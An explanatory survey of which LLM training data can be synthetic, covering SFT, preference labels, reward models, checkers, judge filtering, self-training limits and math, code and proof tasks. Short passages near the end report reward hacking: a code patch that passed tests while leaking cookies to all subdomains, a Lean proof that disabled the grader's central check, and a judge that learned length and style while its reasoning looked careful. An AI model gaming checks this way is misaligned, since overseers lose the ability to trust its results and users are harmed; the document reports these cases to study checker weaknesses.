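# Which Training Data Can Be Synthetic When Human Labels Are Costly

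## Synthetic training data and what human labels cost

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Nobody has to label this data, because the text itself shows which token comes next. During post-training, developers make the model into an assistant that follows instructions, solves problems and operates software. This phase uses examples of good behaviour and judgements about behaviour, and in the early years people supplied nearly all of both.

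A human label is any judgement or demonstration that a person supplies for training, such as an answer, a choice between two answers, a grade, or a recorded action. Synthetic data is training data that a model or an automated pipeline produces, wholly or partly, in the person's place. Developers now use a great deal of it because people are slower and more expensive, but it works better in some domains than in others. A program can check a model's solution to an equation in a fraction of a second, but no comparable check exists for a model's letter to a grieving client. Coverage, meaning how far synthetic data can replace human labels without a loss that matters for the intended use, therefore has to be judged separately for each domain.

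### Where labels enter training

A base model, which has only been pretrained, does little besides continue text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open models Tülu and Olmo, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model gave the name and continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The post-trained model answered in a sentence, gave the dates of the two terms and stopped. Turning a base model into a post-trained one takes prompts, demonstrations, preference pairs and scores, in roughly that order.

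A prompt is a request for the model to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors had to write the first prompts themselves, because customers of the earlier GPT-3 rarely phrased their inputs as instructions. Later, most prompts came from customers. An illustrative prompt is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The choice of prompts determines which tasks the model is trained on, though a prompt doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

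A demonstration pairs a prompt with a response worth imitating. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and the response is three lines ending "Small bowl, endless hope". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate such responses by raising the probability it gives to each response token, given the prompt and the preceding response tokens. It minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and y the response. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

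Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that both people and models can pick the better of two responses well before they can write one as good. This is the reason for using preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. For example, a prompt might ask for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths more. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first.

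Such pairs can train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score r. It is trained to predict the annotators' choices using the rule P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the model after SFT and computes, for each response, the ratio of the probability under the model being trained to the probability under the frozen copy. The loss is −log σ(β(log ratio for the chosen response − log ratio for the rejected one)), so it falls as the chosen response's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy.

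Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores given to its own attempts, making high-scoring attempts more likely. In InstructGPT, the reward model did the scoring, so the 31,000 prompts for this stage needed no further human labels. When an answer is either right or wrong, a checker (a program or execution that decides whether an output is right) can replace the reward model. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, an attempt that ends in 408 gets +1 and one that ends in 398 gets −1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives these scores for this method. A person has to supply at most the reference answer, 408, and for arithmetic a program can compute it.

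Training recipes have grown longer since InstructGPT. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, starts with SFT, then runs RL on reasoning, code and instruction following, followed by RL on three kinds of agent work. It ends with RL from human feedback, which shapes open-ended quality that no checker can judge. The team took all its SFT prompts and responses from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human annotation.

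### What makes a label expensive

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. This price per label is the main cost of preference data for everyday chat. Most careful readers can judge which of two lentil soup recipes is clearer, but a developer needs a very large number of such judgments. In the chapter on preference data, Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and provides weekly deliveries for six weeks, with the buyer discarding a good part of the early batches. Labels also seem to work best on responses from the model being trained or a close relative, so developers need to buy new labels for a new model family, though Lambert concedes that nobody has documented this need well.

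For long documents, the cost of a label depends more on the hours it takes than on the hourly rate. An annotator reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to finish a 100,000-word book before judging a summary of it or writing a question that draws on both the opening and the last chapter. The annotator could compare dozens of chat responses in the same working day.

Annotators for mathematics and code are scarce. According to Lambert, vendors book them weeks ahead, and buyers can't always postpone. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) notes that getting several good worked solutions to the same problem usually takes expensive human supervision or a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. The extra solutions helped in that study, which used a dataset with an average of 23 per problem. SFT on all of them beat RL when the model had 8 or 32 tries at each question.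 Experts who can give professional advice are also scarce, and the shortage is a bigger problem there because checking a physician's advice generally takes another physician, whereas a program can check a mathematician's answer.

For tool use, the hard part is creating the situation in which the agent acts. Van Duijn and colleagues work through a simple case, in which a user asks about the weekend weather in Leiden and whether to bring an umbrella. This requires the user's goal, a forecast tool with a defined format, a call to it with the right city and number of days, the forecast that comes back, and a test that the final answer fits the forecast. The full record of messages, calls and results on one task is called a trajectory, and producing one for an agent that issues refunds inside a company's systems requires far more. The developer needs an environment (software with a state that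 the agent can read and change), customers and orders to fill it, permissions, and a way to reset everything after each attempt, because a half-trained agent should not practise on real accounts.

These costs do overlap. A lawyer who reads a 300-page contract is scarce and slow at once, and charges accordingly.

### Which part the model writes

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part, a definition he acknowledges is very broad. It includes even InstructGPT's preference data, because the contractors ranked responses that a model had written. A more informative description of a dataset specifies who wrote the inputs, who wrote the responses and who supplied the labels.

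Sometimes the model writes only the input. For WANLI, a 2022 dataset that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a language model proposed difficult examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People then filtered and relabelled them. The reverse is also common, with real users writing the questions and a strong model writing the responses. A model can instead supply only the label, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model chooses between two responses based on a written principle.

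A few lines of code can even produce the label. Lambert gives the example prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The developer samples one response to the full prompt and another to only the first sentence. A program checks which response has no capital letters, and that response becomes the chosen one in a preference pair, with no labelling cost.

Models can also do every job, from playing the user to labeling the responses. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had a small model play users with assorted personas and write two responses to each final message. A larger model then voted 32 times on each pair, and the majority decided the label. The whole process cost one to two cents a pair. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes using other developers' models, chiefly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to produce the tasks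 and trajectories for SFT. For part of that stage, the team used no labels and trained on all of the trajectories without filtering them for correctness.

In a given domain, a model may be able to supply some parts of the training data but not others. In mathematics, a model can write thousands of attempts for a checker to label, but a new problem that the model invents has no reference answer. In medicine, a model can write plausible patient questions, and quite possibly good replies, but a physician may still need to judge the replies. If the aim is to learn what a group of people prefers, a model can write both responses, but the label depends on which one those people actually prefer, and a model can only estimate that.

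### How far replacement has gone

According to Lambert's 2026 summary in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, how far synthetic data can replace human data depends on its use. It has largely replaced human-written instruction data (the demonstrations for SFT) because strong models write better responses than most people can at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. Synthetic preference labels perform comparably to human ones in academic experiments, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, language models acting as judges can cheaply grade or compare outputs where no checker exists, but people still have to create the benchmarks and their correct answers. Lambert dates the change to GPT-4-class models, since earlier ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough to write or supervise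 training data.

A person's preference label costs one to ten dollars or more, while Lambert estimates that a model's costs less than a cent, a difference of at least a hundredfold. Lambert's figure is a rough estimate for a single judgement and excludes the cost of producing the responses. Banerjee and colleagues measured a cost of one to two cents, which includes writing the conversation and is still far below the price of a human label.

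As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's labels are less noisy but more systematically biased. Different annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in training, but a model acting as judge can repeat the same mistake many times, and the model in training then learns it. It is hard to tell from outside whether this explains why companies keep paying for human preferences. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outsiders can't test what the private data adds.

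Whether instruction data can be synthetic depends heavily on distillation, which now means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). With access to the teacher's internals, a developer can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Commercial models usually provide only text, so distilling them means SFT on that text. A student trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so in newer versions of distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The strongest teacher isn't always the best one. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work in which small students learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long reasoning. They also warn that the terms of service of most commercial models forbid using the outputs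 to train competitors.

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. It can still distil its largest model into smaller ones, but the largest needs another source of corrections. One method is to train a model towards what it writes when given a hint. Lambert describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, did this for its Composer 2.5 model. A judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found a bug. Training then pushed the model towards its hinted continuation, so that it would later manage without the hint. Another method is to sample many attempts at a problem and train on those that pass a check. Without filtering, repeated training on a model's own output risks model collapse, the loss of rare content and accuracy. Both methods need a source of correction beyond the model's unaided attempts, such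 as a list of bugs or a checker. In a domain without one, the developer of the strongest model still needs people to provide corrections.

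## Five questions to ask before replacing human labels

A developer can ask five questions to find out whether a domain has a usable source of correction. In these questions, "the generator" is the model that writes the synthetic examples.

1. Can a program decide whether an output is right?
2. Can the developer fix the answer first and build the input around it?
3. Is the available judge better at recognising good outputs than the generator is at producing them?
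4. Do competent people agree on the label?
5. Can the developer get realistic inputs?

A program, a fixed answer or a good judge can each supply correct labels, so a domain may need only one of the three. Realistic inputs and agreement among competent people matter in every domain. If the inputs are unrealistic, the model trains on material it will never encounter in use, and if people disagree, there may be no single correct label.

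### Can a program decide whether an output is right?

A Sudoku solution is easy to check, however long the puzzle takes to solve, because a short program can confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Checking an essay can take longer than writing it, because someone has to look up its factual claims one by one.

Both examples come from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei claims in his "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He bases verifiability on five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

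As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Few hard-to-verify benchmarks have existed for AI to fail on, so this record is better evidence of where training works than of where it fails.

A task that fails this question can sometimes be changed so that it passes. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a program can check any number of solutions. A program can also check answers to a competition maths problem against an answer key, and the results of some tool-use tasks against a record of the correct final database. People then do the work once per problem instead of once per attempt. If a person spends 20 minutes writing tests and the model makes 1,000 attempts, each label takes about a second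 of human time.

Verifier's law is appealing partly because checking generally seems easier than solving. That intuition often comes from theoretical computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But every problem in NP is easy to check by definition, so the comparison is little evidence about problems outside it. For example, it's easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

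A customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Much synthetic data work is similar, since a developer can usually discard doubtful examples. Discarding them helps less when a right answer is one with no flaw anywhere. A reviewer can quickly confirm a security hole that someone else has pointed out, but to confirm that there are none, the reviewer has to rule out every input an attacker might try. Training makes this harder because it reinforces whatever passes the check, right or wrong.

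### Can the answer come first?

Sometimes no program can find or check the answer to a given input, but a developer can use reverse construction, which means choosing an answer and having a model write an input to fit it. In the simplest form, a program multiplies two large primes to create a factoring problem whose answer is already known.

In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to closed information extraction, which means listing every fact in a text as a triplet of subject, relation and object, using only the entries in a fixed catalogue. Their catalogue held 2.7 million entities and 888 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. An annotator would have to know all of them, and GPT-3.5 couldn't do the task directly either because it hadn't learned their identifiers.

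The team therefore began with the triplets. They used a random walk through Wikidata to collect small sets of facts that could plausibly appear together, giving extra weight to rare entities and relations. A GPT-3.5 model then wrote a short text for each set, expressing those facts and, ideally, no others. This produced 1.8 million training examples. The median relation occurred 1,380 times, compared with 34 times in REBEL, the largest earlier dataset.

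Josifoski and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted facts that are right) and recall (the share of the right facts that the model extracts) on a scale of 0 to 100. Micro-F1 pools all facts, so common relations count more, while macro-F1 weights every relation equally. SynthIE, a 220-million-parameter model trained on the synthetic data, reached 91.4 micro-F1 on the team's best synthetic test set, while the same architecture trained on REBEL reached 34.6.

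Choosing the answer first doesn't guarantee a correct example, because the model may write a text that doesn't match it. The team checked 50 examples by hand. With the GPT-3.5 variant that wrote the training set, only 57% of the facts in the texts were in the chosen answers, and the texts expressed 70% of the facts in those answers. A better variant, used only for validation and test data, scored 85% and 78%. REBEL scored 29% and 56%, so the synthetic data did better partly because the alternative was so poor.

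Choosing a label first and generating an example to match it fails for humour. A developer can ask a model for a funny joke, but checking whether the joke is funny takes the same judgement as labelling it from scratch.

### Is the judge better than the generator?

When there is no checker and no way to fix the answer, a language model can judge the outputs, and the developer can train on those it accepts. The benefit depends on how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

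Suppose a generator answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 27 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so the developer keeps 34 answers, and 79% of them are right. If the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers instead, it lets through 21 of them, and only 56% of the kept answers are right.

Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones keeps 18 right and 7 wrong out of 100, so 72% of the kept answers are right, and the developer can replace the rejected answers by sampling more. In general, the filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. In the first example that ratio is 9, so the odds go from 30:70 to 270:70. The judge in that example is much less useful on a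 harder question. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, 32% of the kept answers are right.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement from such selection the generation–verification gap. For a generator f and a judge g,

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

J is the average quality of the outputs, which is accuracy for questions with a right answer. The judge's score for an output is û_g, and w turns it into a weight. With a simple filter, the weight is 1 for outputs the developer keeps and 0 for the rest. The expression f[w(û_g)] stands for the generator's outputs after this reweighting. In the examples that start from 30%, the gap is 49 points with the stricter judge and 26 with the laxer one. A relative version divides the gain on each prompt by the room for improvement, so 49 points out of a possible 70 gives about 0.7.

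Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that judged their own answers to maths problems, with 128 answers per problem. The judging methods included the model's probability for the word "Correct", a score from 1 to 10 after some written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method, even though these models solved some of the problems. Medium and large models always gained when they reasoned before judging. With the 1-to-10 score, the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

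When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's pretraining compute and shrank with the generator's, since a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. This is a problem for the developer of the strongest model, who has the subtlest mistakes to catch and no stronger judge to use. Combining methods helped somewhat. When Qwen-2 72B kept only the answers that passed three kinds of self-check, its gap on maths was 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each check alone.

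Grade-school maths therefore passes this question, except with very small models. Sudoku is easy for a program to check but was harder than maths for a model to judge. On 4×4 puzzles, only the largest models gained much from filtering, which raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Trivia failed at every model size. On 3,610 factual questions, no Qwen-2 model improved by even one percentage point, probably because recognising the right name took the same knowledge as recalling it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the model size needed to pass on each task has probably changed.

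Later work complicates the result on trivia. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. In tests during training, the models consistently recognised the facts before they could state them. This gap was widest at intermediate levels of exposure, because a model could do neither after too little exposure and could usually do both after enough. The training loss did not show when the gap was widest, so a developer has to measure it on answers already known to be right or wrong.

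Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when they asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which receive very different amounts of coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If those rates held for its own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. They may well not hold, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model is presumably more likely to accept its own mistakes than other wrong answers. That difference may also help explain why Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers, found almost no gap.

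Model judges are particularly weak on outdated facts. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the open models on a changed answer, the models generated the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge like this would let obsolete answers into the training data.

### Why self-judging runs out

Even where a model can usefully judge its own answers, the benefit doesn't last. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted. Within two or three rounds, the benefit had fallen almost to zero, at a similar rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

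The answers also became less diverse. The chance that at least one of k attempts was right rose for small k and fell for large k. The models had become more reliable on problems they could often solve, but had lost some of their rare successes, perhaps because they rejected correct answers that looked unusual. Some of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from judging, which is why the 7B and 14B models gained more than the gap predicted.

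Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, account for this kind of limit with the data processing inequality, a theorem that no processing of data can add information about the data's source. Let X be the task and Zₜ the model after t rounds. The mutual information I(X; Zₜ) measures how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the task. If each round trains only on the model's own output, then

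I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

An outside signal S, such as a checker or a fixed judge, raises the limit:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The extra term is the information about the task that the signal carries and the model lacks.

Models can still improve by judging their own answers, because a model can contain enough information to recognise a right answer without usually producing one. Filtering uses some of that ability to improve the model's answers. Once filtering has made the gains it can, more rounds don't improve the answers further, which fits the pattern that Song and colleagues found.

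Li, Sun and Deng concede that their criterion is largely a formal version of an intuition. It also sets only an upper limit, so a good signal makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it. The framework doesn't predict how many examples a method needs. In practice, it adds a reason to check that the signal stays independent of the model. In one of their projects, a judge worked out its criteria from each conversation and then trained on its previous verdicts. It became stricter every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the responses never changed.

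A model can learn the wrong thing even from an independent signal. For another judge, the team took all the correct solutions from a verbose model family and all the incorrect ones from a terse one. The judge learned to judge solutions by length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, and its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. Mixing the sources solved the problem.

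Li, Sun and Deng also argue for coarse signals over specific ones. Suppose a question has 1,024 acceptable answers. SFT on one reference answer also trains the model to prefer that answer over the other 1,023, which can add up to 10 bits of information unrelated to correctness. A verdict of right or wrong treats all 1,024 alike. This may be why RL on correctness often carries over to new problems better than SFT on worked solutions. The argument is weaker against demonstrations in general, because when a model almost never succeeds, a verdict of "wrong" carries very little information, and a demonstration can show the model something it would not have tried.

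### Do competent people agree on the label?

Readers mostly agree on whether a news story is about sport or business, but agree much less on whether a joke is funny. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether this difference affects how well synthetic data works. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 texts for each label in ten classification tasks. The zero-shot prompts gave only the label and the kind of text, while the few-shot prompts also included some real examples. They then trained small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on equal amounts of real or synthetic data and tested them against the real datasets' labels.

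The subjectivity ranking comes from 540 comparisons by 54 crowd workers, who saw two tasks at a time and chose the more objective one. Workers also labelled a sample of texts from each task. The table lists the tasks from least to most subjective and gives macro-F1 for BERT. Agreement is the average share of workers who chose the most popular label.

| Task | Agreement | Real data | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
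|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.80 | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relation between entities | 0.78 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film review sentiment | 0.76 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Text message spam | 0.73 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 0.69 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 0.68 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotion in tweets | 0.64 | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 0.64 | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
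| Financial sentiment | 0.57 | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 0.68 | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

With zero-shot data, the four least subjective tasks lost between 3 and 7 points, and the other six lost 27 on average. Sarcasm and humour fell almost to the level of guessing. Real examples in the prompt helped on nearly every task and raised humour to 86.9. Irony was unusual because few-shot data beat real data by 9 points with both classifiers. Li and colleagues suggest that ironic tweets are a form of creative writing that suits language models, but this leaves unclear why few-shot sarcasm data still trailed real data by 26 points.

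Within most tasks, classifiers trained on zero-shot data also did better on texts workers agreed about. Classifiers trained on real data showed the same pattern more weakly, so some of the texts workers disagreed about may just be harder to classify.

Subjectivity is probably not the whole explanation. About seven workers labelled each humour text, and their average agreement was 0.68, close to the 0.66 that seven people tossing coins would average. Yet BERT, trained on real data, scored 97.0 against the dataset's labels, which would be very surprising if those labels recorded a taste that readers don't share. The funny and unfunny texts more likely differ in some other way, such as their source, and GPT-3.5 needed examples to reproduce the difference. The workers agreed least on financial sentiment, but they may just not have known the vocabulary. Agreement among financial analysts would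 be a better test, which is why the question is about competent people.

These scores come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is long out of date, and Li and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold even for GPT-4. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) offers a more recent comparison, though not a repeat, using data generated by open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. On sentiment, training on synthetic data gave 38 to 43% accuracy, compared with 58% for human data. On emotions in tweets, the scores were 26 to 41 for synthetic data and 59 for human data. Synthetic data from these small generators was still well behind human data for subjective labels.

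Their worst result, however, came from dependency parsing, a task with firm rules for marking which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. Synthetic data scored 9 to 25, compared with 93 for human data. The generators struggled to produce valid parses, and two of the models failed so consistently that the researchers left them out. People agree on the right label for news topics but not for humour. Parsing shows that agreement isn't enough, because the generator may still be unable to supply the right label.

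### Can the developer get realistic inputs?

OpenAI could get realistic inputs for InstructGPT once customers were sending prompts to its models. Real inputs are often much cheaper than labels because users produce them anyway. They are harder to get when a product has no users yet or when privacy rules block access to the records. The developer then has to rely on a model to simulate what people will write.

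SynthIE scored 91.4 micro-F1 on synthetic test texts but 48.1 on 360 real texts that Josifoski and colleagues annotated by hand. The model trained on REBEL's noisy real data scored 62.2 on those same real texts. The synthetic texts were supposed to contain only facts that fit the catalogue. Real texts contain many statements that don't, such as "He plays the guitar", where the instrument is clear but nothing identifies the person. SynthIE had learned to turn every statement into triplets, so it did the same with these, and only 53% of the facts it extracted were right.

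The real texts favoured the rival model somewhat, because they had the same uneven mix of relations as its training data. Both models scored about 33 on macro-F1. A larger SynthIE, with 770 million parameters, reached 61.3 micro-F1 and 51.0 macro-F1. Josifoski and colleagues suggest adding synthetic texts with statements that the model should ignore. That would probably help, but the problem showed up only on real texts, because the synthetic test set came from the same pipeline as the synthetic training data.

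Generated inputs also tend to resemble one another. Li and colleagues found that synthetic texts were generally less varied than real ones, especially for subjective tasks. Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as they needed, partly because so many examples were near-duplicates. A modest number of real inputs can partly fix this. When Li and colleagues drew few-shot examples from a tenth of the real training data, BERT's average score rose by 10.6 points over the zero-shot version. A developer with only a few hundred real inputs can use some as examples in prompts but should keep the rest for testing.

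## Mathematics, code and formal proof

In mathematics and programming, a program can often label the model's attempts, so a developer mainly needs problems that come with an answer or a set of tests. For example, in one problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The reference answer is 14, since 14/35 = 2/5.

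Suppose the model writes eight solutions. A program compares each final answer with 14. Six solutions match. The other two expand 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 and end with 7. Rejection sampling keeps the six for SFT and discards the two.

RL with verifiable rewards uses the same check but also learns from the failures. Each solution gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and its advantage is r minus the average reward for that problem. The average here is 0.75, so each right solution has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Training makes the solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

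*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared rejection sampling with RL on Mistral-7B. Rejection sampling raised the model's accuracy from 77.9% to 79.0% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 29.9% on the competition problems in MATH. RL, using a reward model that learned from right and wrong final answers, raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. The comparison may understate the benefit of rejection sampling, because the model's earlier training data already included similar material.

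Code can be checked by running tests instead of comparing it with a known answer. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 bug-fixing tasks, and 36% of the attempts passed the tests. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 of the successful attempts, using at most three per task because repeated easy tasks made the model worse. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, rose from about 7% to 40.2%.

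### What each checker leaves unchecked

Comparing final answers doesn't check the reasoning. A solution to the fraction problem could include the wrong equation 5x = 6x + 14, lose a minus sign later and still reach the right answer, 14. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding such mistakes, has 3,400 model-written solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted 521 solutions with a wrong step but a right answer. About half of these came from Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark. The team also hand-checked a Qwen model's solutions that had reached the right answer, and again found more flawed reasoning on harder problems.

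Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a program can pass and still fail on other inputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch (a proposed change to the code) that sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website even when the user had turned that off. The patch passed its tests, and the trajectory (the record of the model's steps) became training data.

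A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, so a proof that passes has no gaps. But a person or a model first has to translate the problem into a formal statement, and the proof assistant doesn't check whether the translation is faithful. Suppose the translation of the fraction problem treats all the numbers as natural numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 2/5 becomes 0. If x is 10, the fraction is 10/23, which also becomes 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that 10 solves the equation. Using rational numbers fixes this error, but someone has to notice it first.

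The guarantee also depends on running the proof assistant properly. In one benchmark task that Rajan attacked, the grader accepted a Lean proof that had switched off the central check.

### Making more problems

The easiest way to get a new problem with a known answer is to vary an old one. For example, if a fraction equals p/q and its denominator is b less than a times its numerator, the numerator is bp/(ap − q). A program can fill in new numbers and compute the answer. With a = 4, b = 5 and a fraction equal to 1/3, the numerator is 5. These variants all use the same method, so adding more probably stops helping fairly soon. A model can vary the situation more freely, but the old answer may no longer be correct.

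Software tasks are harder to collect. SWE-bench starts from real bug fixes and then has to rebuild the software as it was before each one. In SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues first install one version of a project and confirm that most of its tests pass, then insert bugs. They keep a bug if it breaks at least one test that used to pass. The original code provides a known fix, and a model writes the bug report. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's work.

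The table compares four ways of inserting bugs. For the last column, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 500 successful trajectories for each method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| How the bug is made | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug to a function | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
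| A program alters the code at random | 40.2% | under 0.01¢ | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a real change | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |

The scores have margins of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the last three methods are practically tied. Asking a model for a bug gave the most usable candidates but the least useful training data. Rewriting may work better because the model isn't told to make a mistake, so its bugs are ones a programmer could plausibly introduce. The model-written bug reports worked about as well as the originals, with scores of 7.7% and 7.8%.

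It is less clear whether inserted bugs are as useful as real ones. *SWE-smith* reports a score about 8 points higher than SWE-Gym, a smaller dataset of real issues, with about the same number of trajectories, but the SWE-Gym result came from a different agent system. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared the datasets under the same setup and found SWE-smith slightly worse, despite its size. That team concludes that real data is inherently better, though it was promoting its own dataset of real tasks. Training on that dataset raised a Qwen model from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

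*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) combines the two sources. A real fix turns faulty code into correct code, so reversing it gives an example of correct code becoming faulty. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 projects, and it can insert similar bugs in other code. Bugs from the model's two versions were judged more realistic in 55.9% and 61.2% of comparisons.

In self-play, the model invents its own problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Zhao and colleagues in which a model writes coding problems of suitable difficulty, solves them and trains on the results. This suits code because a solution can be checked by running it.

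### Marking every step

Step labels mark which steps of a solution are correct, so they can reveal bad reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. They once required expensive expert work, and researchers have since tried several substitutes for the experts. This makes step labels a good test of how far synthetic labels can replace human ones.

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They mostly saw wrong-answer solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation with a model as the labeller, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

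A process reward model trained on the labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. An outcome reward model learns only from whether final answers are right. On 234 exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, picking the best of 100 solutions with the process model gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

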